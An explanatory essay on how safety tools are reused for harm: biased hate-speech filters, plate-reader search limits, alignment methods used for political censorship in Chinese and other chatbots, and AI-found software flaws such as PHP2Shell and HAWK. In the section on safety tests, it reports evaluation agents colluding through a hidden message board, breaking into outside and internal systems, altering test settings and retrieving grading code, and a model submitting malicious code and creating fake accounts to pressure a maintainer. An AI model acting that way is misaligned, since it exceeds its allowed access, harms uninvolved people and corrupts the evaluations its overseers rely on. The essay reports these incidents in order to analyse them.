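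The government denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions. Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for their political speech. A credible report describes a plan for the AI programme, but there is no public evidence that a model flagged any particular student. A classifier used this way would have to separate support for a terrorist group from criticism of a war, and people disagree sharply about where that boundary lies.

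### Hate-speech filters that flag minorities

A detector can harm the people it should protect even if its target never changes. Platforms use hate-speech classifiers partly to protect minorities from abuse. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined several collections of tweets labelled for training such classifiers. Labellers had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on those labels learned the same pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive than other tweets.

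When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers became significantly less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that much of the error came from people judging a phrase without knowing how speakers of that dialect use it, and that better instructions can reduce it.

Later models still have this problem. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, including replies that argued against hatred, but missed hatred expressed in coded language. Changing the score at which a service flags a post cannot fix both errors, so developers need a model that more reliably scores hateful posts above harmless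 ones.

### Purpose limits, audits and search logs

The main legal defence against extension is purpose limitation, the EU data protection rule against reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. But a separate EU directive lets the police reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so protection there depends largely on individual states.

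Illinois passed a camera law in 2020 to help investigate expressway shootings and other crimes. In 2023 it banned sharing plate data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). The ban did not stop the Johnson County search from reaching Illinois cameras. A state audit in August 2025 also found that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois data. The official who announced the finding did not say that the agency was looking for immigrants, according to ABC News' *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*. Illinois Times quotes a suggestion that the agency may have been investigating human trafficking.

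The law failed to prevent the access, but it gave the state grounds to object, and Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies nationwide. In August 2026 the company announced a setting that lets a city allow searches of its data for some offences and block searches for others, such as immigration enforcement. The setting will presumably work only if the officer running the search gives the true reason.

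Abelson and colleagues prefer limits built into the equipment. Their example is a speed camera that detects only speeding cars at one location. A plate reader that immediately deleted every plate not on a hotlist would have made the Johnson County search impossible, though it would not stop a police force from selecting the immigration list. Immediate deletion would also hinder some investigations, because police often learn about a crime after the car has passed. Flock has cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and says that more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate happen within a week. Existing customers keep their current storage periods unless they choose to change them.

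Search logs have worked better as evidence than as prevention. Journalists, researchers and campaigners found the immigration and abortion searches by requesting logs in which officers had openly typed their reasons. Officers who expect outsiders to read the logs can write vaguer reasons. Flock plans to require a case code for every search, except in emergencies, by the end of 2026. The requirement should make purely personal searches riskier, but it would do little about immigration searches or the Texas case, where the sergeant entered a real case number.

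Flock will also require every police customer to use software that flags abnormal searches, which only about a third had adopted voluntarily. The company says its reviews have been linked to several arrests. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, replies that nobody knows what share of misuse the tool catches, because the total amount of misuse is unknown. Independent auditors could estimate this share by planting fake improper searches and counting how many the tool flags. Somebody also has to act on the flags. The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, says understaffed reviewers cannot audit logs effectively, and in some towns the reviewer is the police chief.

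A list of images is hard to audit. Apple said that an outside organisation might verify its hash list, but checking that two organisations supplied the same hash does not show what is in the picture. An auditor would need legal permission to look at the abuse images. A police hotlist is much easier to check because residents can ask which boxes the local force has ticked, as EFF suggests. But EFF warns that a force can tick the immigration box again later if the cameras stay up.

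## AI alignment methods used for censorship

AI companies also train chatbots to avoid certain subjects, and in China the government chooses many of those subjects. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, describes a test in which a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. The set must cover pornography and the promotion of terrorism, which AI companies elsewhere restrict too, but it must also cover "harming the national image".

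Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann warn about political uses of alignment methods in *Position*, their paper on dual-use alignment presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A developer who can train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can also train it to withhold a historical fact. Ball and Hackemann also worry about manipulation, because a developer can train a model to give slanted answers, and users may not notice the slant.

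### Three stages of control

Developers can shape a model at three stages. They choose what it learns from during pre-training, when it processes a huge collection of text. In post-training, they adjust it to favour some answers over others. Once the model is in use, they can add hidden instructions and filters. Ball and Hackemann compare what somebody would need in order to control information at each stage:

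| | Filtering training data | Preference training and guidelines | System prompts and output filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training process | The model's weights | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
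| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

### Filtering the training data

Developers filter training text with lists of words and websites, or with a classifier like the one Anthropic's researchers used to remove text about weapons. A censor could use a similar classifier to remove accounts of a massacre. According to Ball and Hackemann, a keyword list can remove text about a particular event fairly easily, but removing a viewpoint takes a more sophisticated classifier. A model trained on no text about an event cannot describe it unless later training or the user supplies the facts.

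The Chinese standard applies this method to politics. It requires companies to reject any source whose content is more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy", and to filter the sources they do use. Under its guidance, companies should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks to "socialist core values". Three of these risks are openly political: subverting state power, endangering national security or the national image, and undermining national unity and social stability.

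Filtering training data probably achieves only part of what the authorities want. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) consider it effectively impossible to exclude every objectionable document from so much data. Chinese chatbots still produce forbidden answers, which other software then has to remove.

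A government can also influence foreign models by controlling what its own media publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. Ball and Hackemann treat this difference as an indirect result of filtering. It seems closer to a side effect of press control, because the foreign developers did not use an alignment method to create it.

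### Preference training and written guidelines

The main method of the second stage is the one OpenAI used on GPT-2, with a reward model that learns from human raters' choices. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When a language model is trained on human ratings, whoever instructs the raters decides what it learns to refuse. If a company's instructions lead raters to choose a refusal over a full answer 90 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score the refusal higher by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. The calculation is the same whether the question is about nerve gas or the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

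Written guidelines make it cheaper to change how a model answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of principles, and the developer trains it further on the resulting preferences. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. With either method, a developer can edit the principles or policy and repeat the training without recruiting new raters.

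China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers. Companies must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann take these figures from a 2024 Wall Street Journal article.

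The 2025 standard sets much lower minimums, with 2,000 test questions and 500 that a model should refuse. The minimum for each risk is 20 refusal questions, so a company could comply with only 60 on the three openly political risks. If the newspaper's figures are right, the regulator has in practice demanded far more than the published minimums and put more weight on politics. The standard also suggests that companies use the test questions to improve the model and then retest it, which turns the test into training material.

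A company cannot pass by having its model refuse every question. The standard has a second set of at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an earlier Financial Times report that the CAC had limited how many questions a model could decline in its safety tests.

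This limit keeps chatbots useful, but it also requires companies to supply politically acceptable answers, which pushes them from censorship towards manipulation. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that one Chinese model, when asked about internet censorship, replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

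The evidence for the rules is strong because the government published the standard itself, but less is known about how strictly officials apply it. The Georgetown University centre that published the English translation says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete. However, many companies must register with the regulator before launching a service. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services were registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu report that the CAC also ran an enforcement campaign that year and publicly named companies that had improved their blocking of political content.

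### System prompts and output filters

A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that a company adds to the start of each conversation. Companies also run separate classifiers or keyword lists that check the user's question, the model's answer or both. Neither method alters the model itself, and a company can rewrite a system prompt almost instantly. A more accurate classifier helps a censor as much as it helps anyone else.

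Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of President Xi Jinping with a refusal. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested this kind of blocking systematically by putting 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese services, five times each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Such large differences under the same national rules suggest that companies have considerable discretion.

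Four of the five services consistently blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" before the model answered. In other cases, an answer began to appear, then an error message replaced it. Only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered these later blocks did so in all five runs. DeepSeek usually removed its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because the answer contained Xi's name. That was probably a false positive even by the censor's standards.

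Programmers who connect to DeepSeek directly can run into the same kind of block. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent DeepSeek's R1 model 646 politically sensitive topics and sometimes got back only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

Ablove and colleagues argue that Chinese companies need these filters because alignment alone is too unreliable to satisfy strict laws. This weakens part of Ball and Hackemann's case, because keyword blocking is much older than chatbots and some of the most visible censorship in Chinese services therefore depends little on alignment research.

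### Grok and political pressure in the United States

The main American example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. The chatbot's tone soon changed, apparently because xAI had edited its system prompt. Some of the edits, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to give antisemitic answers, praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust's death toll, which xAI evidently had not intended.

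Ball and Hackemann also write that xAI purposely realigned Grok to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but the evidence that this was company policy is weaker. One of the New York Times articles they cite attributes the episode to a change by an employee, which xAI called unauthorised. It is also debatable whether changing Grok's system prompt counts as repurposing a safety tool, because companies also use system prompts to set a chatbot's role and tone.

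The US government has also pressured AI companies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke" AI, and his administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers models that federal agencies buy, and its stated reason is that such instructions make answers less truthful. A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC was concerned that companies secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions, contrary to what consumers reasonably expect.

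In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the FTC's premise speculative and quotes an objection that all but one of its examples are hypothetical. A rule on government purchases leaves everyone else free to choose another model, but consumer-protection cases over political answers would come much closer to state control of content, because officials would have to decide which answers count as distorted.

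### Measuring political refusals

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. Many of the topics came from social media posts that Chinese censors had removed and Wikipedia pages they had blocked. Of the four Chinese models, when asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Some replies were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

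Different training data may explain part of the gap. If it explained all of it, the language of the question should have mattered at least as much as the model's origin, but it mattered much less. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't just more likely to refuse everything. ChatGLM refused least often of the four and came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, but it also had academic origins. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals.

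*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison using newer models. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. Kimi offered a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

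The Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 42 percent of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. This suggests that criticism of the government was not the only trigger for refusal. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people.

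The same study found only weak evidence that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for similarly harmful non-political ones, but this difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models. The effect of setting a request in China was also much smaller when they repeated the place-name test in Chinese. The models often deflected instead of refusing, for example by recommending official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, so counting only refusals would miss many unhelpful answers.

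American models showed a milder form of the same pattern, refusing 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found something similar in ten commercial models, most of them American. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. It sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of those about places with restrictive ones. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* lists the restrictive places as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey.

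The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, and the models' own explanations are unreliable. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote flyers against President Trump and King Charles III. Ball and Hackemann suggest that companies may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to avoid the cost of regional versions. Another possibility is that ordinary safety training has taught models to treat criticism of the Saudi crown prince as dangerous for the user.

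### What counts as misuse

Every form of alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count an application as misuse if it meets either of two conditions:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge their decisions.

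China's political refusal lists meet the first condition fairly clearly. The Oversight Board cites the UN Human Rights Committee's view that laws against criticising the government are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Chinese officials could reply that their rules protect national security and social stability. Human-rights law does allow some limits on speech for security, so somebody still has to decide which limits are legitimate. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and offer their test only for the clearest cases.

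The second condition is harder to apply. Many ordinary refusals protect a company from lawsuits or bad publicity, and few users can find out why a model refused. Read literally, the condition could cover a model that won't quote a song because its maker fears a copyright claim. The condition fits Grok better, since the owner's opinions drove the changes. But newspaper owners also choose their papers' politics, and people rarely call that misuse when readers know about it. The secrecy of the changes is therefore a better reason to object than the owner's influence.

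Whether every refusal is censorship depends on the definition. Pan and Xu use the word only for restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out. An American model's refusal to mock the king of Thailand would count only if somebody found such a requirement. This definition is clear, but researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone why it refused. Some refusals have innocent causes. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) noticed that they had sometimes counted a reply as a refusal when the model said only that it didn't know the politician.

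*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a prompt to see whether the model still refuses. If refusals fall, politics was probably the trigger. But the edit might also remove a real danger, such as a call for violence against a minister. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the activity the same and changing only the place. Even so, organising a petition is riskier for the user in Beijing than in Atlanta, so a refusal could still be meant to protect the user. Explaining the risk and then helping would usually serve that user better.

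### Other means of censorship and the role of courts

Governments can also censor AI without alignment methods, for example by banning a model outright. Western chatbots are not available in China. AI censorship therefore does not depend on alignment research, but alignment makes it more selective. A ban is visible to everyone and deprives a country of a useful technology. An aligned model can help with programming and homework while avoiding politics, and users may not realise that anything is missing. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

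Some critics of the warning expect courts to prevent misuse in democracies. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act prohibit some forms of manipulation and require companies to disclose information. In the United States, courts would probably rule that the Constitution bars the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but the Constitution may also protect a company that chooses to slant its own model. Courts offer no protection in countries where they enforce censorship themselves.

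### Auditing, competition and awareness

Ball and Hackemann want companies to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure to the authorities does not help when the state is the censor, so they also call for standard tests that outsiders can run without the company's cooperation. Most existing tests cover only one country or a narrow range of topics. Researchers would need to design new tests that count deflections and false answers as well as refusals, and repeat them often because companies keep changing their models.

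The Oversight Board's more modest proposal is that companies publish government requests that affect their models' answers, and tell users when a legal restriction or company policy has shaped a reply. Social media companies already publish some reports of this kind. These disclosures could help establish why a model answers as it does, which outside tests cannot determine.

Ball and Hackemann's second remedy is competition. They argue that no model is perfectly neutral, so people need a variety to choose from, as they do with newspapers. This helps users who can use several models that really differ, but it does much less for people in China, where every approved service has to follow the same rules.

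Chinese models that companies elsewhere download add to the variety of models available, but they may carry restrictions. Liu and colleagues explain that a restriction in a model's weights remains in every downloaded copy, while one in the original company's service applies only there. They could not tell from their experiments which kind they were measuring.

The third remedy is public awareness. Even short lessons have helped people recognise misinformation, and Ball and Hackemann propose similar lessons on AI censorship. They also want researchers to discuss the possible misuse of their own work more seriously than impact statements usually do. Awareness is hardest to create among the people who need it most. Pan and Xu point out that politically informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test a chatbot. People who ask because they don't know the answer can't easily spot an omission.

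Ball and Hackemann consider the case for halting alignment research but do not propose a halt. Chatbots can supply dangerous instructions and Word does not, so the fact that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content is a weak argument for letting adults get whatever they ask for from a chatbot. Ball and Hackemann cite reported suicides that they link to missing or faulty alignment, and the help that unprotected models could give criminals and terrorists. They expect the danger to grow as AI systems act with less human supervision. A halt would also do little for people who live under censorship now, because their governments already have keyword filters and the published training methods.

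## Finding software flaws for defence and for attack

In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used an AI model to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. The flaw could let attackers run commands on other people's web servers. Calif reported it to PHP's maintainers, who released a fix ten weeks later. A criminal trying to break into those websites would have done nearly the same research and could have used the same model.

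### The shared work and the race that follows

Someone looking for flaws reads a program's code, guesses where it might mishandle something unexpected, and tests the guess. If the guess is right, a defender fixes or reports the flaw, while an attacker exploits it in someone else's system.

Defenders often have to build a working attack, called a proof of concept, because so many reports are mistaken. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), PHP's security team had published 15 flaws since 1 July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A proof of concept shows that a report is real and urgent, but it also gives an attacker most of what they need. The repair can reveal the flaw too, since anyone can compare the new version of a program with the old one.

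Flaw-finding has one advantage over predicting toxicity. A poison stays poisonous after a chemist identifies it, but a flaw is gone from every system whose owner installs the repair. The defender therefore gains if owners install repairs before a working attack spreads. If N systems have the flaw and F(t) is the share repaired t days after release, an attack that starts working on day t can reach

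N × (1 − F(t))

systems. Suppose a million servers have a flaw. Half of their owners never update, and among the rest, half of the servers still unrepaired get the repair each week.

- If the attack works on the day of release, it can reach all 1,000,000 servers.
- If it takes two weeks, it can reach 500,000 + 125,000 = 625,000.
- If it takes ten weeks, it can reach about 500,500.

Slowing the attackers down helps the owners who update and does nothing for the others.

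### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP's maintainers had an early warning in 2024, when a developer repairing a problem from an outside audit noticed the first signs of what became one of two critical flaws. Nobody could then show how to attack it. Each proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking software that other people had built on PHP, and the security team worked by consensus, so the repair stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay a structural failure. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action, which is a little unfair to a team that had developed several competing repairs but could not choose between them.

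On 30 July 2026, Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, sent its own report on 24 August. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Wiz used that model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

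The three teams were not fully independent, because OpenAI had paid for Calif's audit. Still, all three reported the problem within two weeks, though nobody had managed to exploit it in 2024. This suggests that a skilled attacker could also have found it that summer.

The repair became the foundation's top security priority. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination with maintainers, researchers and security providers to prepare protections before the announcement. The release was due on 22 October, but the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online two days earlier. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept spreading after the firm deleted it. According to the foundation, the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the repair in advance, published it early on 21 October, while most PHP users were still waiting for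 it. Greig reports that Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment.

The maintainers released the fixes later that day, one day early. By then the British and EU cybersecurity agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline, and hundreds of websites were down. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

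### What attackers managed to do

At least one attacker acted before the leak. Amazon's security team traced an attempt to use the flaws back to 17 October, three days before the catalogue numbers spread and four days before the repairs (statement quoted in Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The public evidence does not show whether somebody had leaked the details privately or somebody else had found the flaws. Mass activity began only after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

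Most of that activity consisted of attempts. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a research laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 of them by 26 October, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Successes were much rarer, and the best public evidence of them came from Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity and runs decoy servers to attract attackers. On 24 October attackers ran commands on three of these servers. Karimi warned that his configuration made the attack easier than usual, so the result shows that the attack could work but not how often it would work elsewhere.

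Two days later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed both flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, notes that CISA named no victims and described no evidence in the listing. The security company Palo Alto Networks had blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency, then withdrew the statement because it could not confirm the connection.

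The most serious allegation comes from Dream, an Israeli security company co-founded by the creator of the Pegasus spyware. Dream said that attackers in a suspected Chinese campaign had combined one of the PHP flaws with another weakness to break into 24 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into an organisation's network. The attackers apparently focused on two firewalls in an environment affiliated with the US government. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report. Greig (2026) adds in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that a second company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws.

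Dream's account is detailed, and an outside expert found it consistent with a known group, but it rests on one company's evidence. If it is right, most of the break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, when a fix for PHP already existed but was not yet protecting those firewalls. Dream also thought the attackers had developed their method independently. If so, they did the same kind of work as the defenders but did not necessarily reuse anything the defenders had made.

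In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins is poor evidence that it did, because sites that went offline or quickly updated were no longer targets. Trail of Bits, a security firm that was also auditing PHP, reportedly built an attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers and kept it private. The flaws may therefore have been dangerous enough to justify the alarm, and attackers may have lacked a reliable way to use them at scale.

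Early reports on a set of critical flaws in WordPress, the website software, found no confirmed attacks, but Mishcon's *critical wordpress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation* describes how quickly that changed once proof-of-concept material was public. This sequence supports keeping working attacks private for a while, though attackers may also have been studying the patch in the meantime.

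The October PHP repairs are also unlikely to protect every system. They cover versions back to 8.2, but a scan found at least 758,000 internet addresses running older versions. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a repair. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete October repair, so owners who had updated promptly had to update again.

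### HAWK, a flaw found before anyone was exposed

Fixing a flaw before attackers exploit it is much easier when nobody is using the product yet. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, was a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

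In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. The search took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com.

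Anthropic could publish the attack without endangering anyone's signatures because no one had deployed HAWK, so N in the formula above was zero. If governments and companies had already built HAWK into their products, the same paper would have forced them to rush to replace it everywhere. The $100,000 looks cheap by comparison, which is a good reason to use such models to test new standards before adoption. The argument is weaker for systems already in use, where a similar discovery would put the finder in Calif's position.

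### Safety tests that caused harm themselves

An attacker who copies a proof of concept and uses it on a stranger's server is repurposing a defender's work. In two incidents in July 2026, by contrast, AI models attacked real targets during tests meant to measure what they could do in computer security, and no outsider had taken anything from the testers.

In the first case, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

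According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research machines on 19 July. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The reported damage therefore includes intrusions at two organisations and a compromised test, because scores are unreliable when agents can change the test conditions.

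OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The claim about safeguards is still an allegation, but METR's findings document the break-in itself well.

In the second incident, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

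Testers can sensibly switch safeguards off to learn what a model could do for somebody who had got around them, since they learn little about that from a model that refuses every task. Doing so also removes a layer of protection for everyone the model can reach, so the test needs a closed network. A closed network makes the test less realistic, but that is better than a volunteer programmer receiving malicious code. In the OpenAI case, the agents were supposed to be isolated and were not, so testers also have to check that the isolation works.

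The institute then replayed the scenario to see what would have prevented the attack, and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A written warning therefore cannot replace isolation. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test and might not carry over to ordinary use.

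Both incidents are closer to side effects than to repurposing, which affects the remedy. Keeping a proof of concept secret or limiting who can use a model is meant to stop outsiders, and would not have prevented either incident, because OpenAI and the institute were the kind of users that such limits allow.

### Limited release of the strongest security models

AI companies now withhold some of their most capable security models from the public and offer them to selected defenders, much as developers of some biological models restrict access to toxicity predictors. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes Patch the Planet as a way for open-source projects to use OpenAI models that are otherwise closed to them. The PHP Foundation has scanned its code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and checks reports with Daybreak Red, an OpenAI tool. OpenAI has also committed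 $1 billion to subsidise access to its Daybreak programme for defenders who lack resources, a commercial example of giving priority to defensive technology.

The argument for this policy is that it gives defenders a head start. OpenAI calls it a "Defender's Window", a period in which AI can find serious flaws before criminals do. The window has to be long enough to cover three delays:

time to find the flaw + time to repair it + time to install the repair

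Calif reported the PHP flaw 12 days after the audit began, and the maintainers released a repair 71 days later. A head start of less than 83 days would have ended before any ordinary server was safe. Careful owners then take weeks more to install a repair, and others may never install it.

The PHP discovery is weaker evidence for limiting the release of models than it first appears. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tooling, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Krazit's description of the programme can still be accurate, since the programme may offer restricted models that Calif didn't use. But if Calif is right, an attacker with the same expertise could have made the discovery without special access. The case is a stronger argument for paying experts to audit important software than for limiting the release of models.

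Attackers already have AI tools too. Dream found signs that the people behind the firewall campaign had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This gives reason to doubt that attackers will wait for the best models to become public, although it does not show that a model wrote the attack.

The main objection to limited release is that it leaves everyone outside the programme exposed. A company that chooses which defenders get a model will naturally think first of famous projects and large customers. A small firm that makes firewalls, or a volunteer who maintains an obscure piece of code, may face attackers who have better tools. Subsidies help if these people know about them and have time to use what they get. The PHP team had too few people who understood the relevant code, and more powerful scanning also brought it many more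 reports to check.

Opening the models to everybody would solve only part of this problem. It would help competent defenders whom the companies had overlooked, but attackers could also search abandoned servers for flaws that the owners would not look for. Limited release is therefore easier to defend as a temporary measure with wide eligibility than as a permanent privilege for a few large firms.

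Advance warning of a flaw raises the same problem on a shorter timescale. Every organisation that receives the repair early can protect its users, but each one is also another possible leak. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n organisations, or about 18 percent for ten and 64 percent for fifty. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that after the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for handling such discoveries, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns first. Maintainers know best who depends on their code, but the PHP embargo broke down among organisations they had good reason to include.

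## How to judge whether safety work reduces harm

Calif's audit of PHP led to a fix that protected the websites whose owners installed it. It also led to an accidentally published video of a working attack, which may have put owners who were slower to install the fix in more danger. Whether the audit reduced harm depends on what would have happened without it. The audit prevented a great deal of damage if criminals were about to find the flaw, but it may have caused more break-ins than it prevented if nobody else would have found the flaw for ten years.

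### Counting both terms

Compared with that counterfactual, the effect of a safety tool is:

net reduction in harm = harm prevented in the intended use − harm enabled by reuse

False alarms and side effects in the intended use reduce the first term. Both terms exclude harm that people would have prevented or caused without the tool. Suppose defenders use a flaw-finding tool to stop 100 break-ins, and attackers use it to carry out 60.

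- Defenders would have stopped 90 of the 100 with older tools, so the new tool prevented 10.
- Attackers would have managed 45 of the 60 with older tools, so the new tool enabled 15.
- The net reduction is 10 − 15 = −5, or five extra break-ins.

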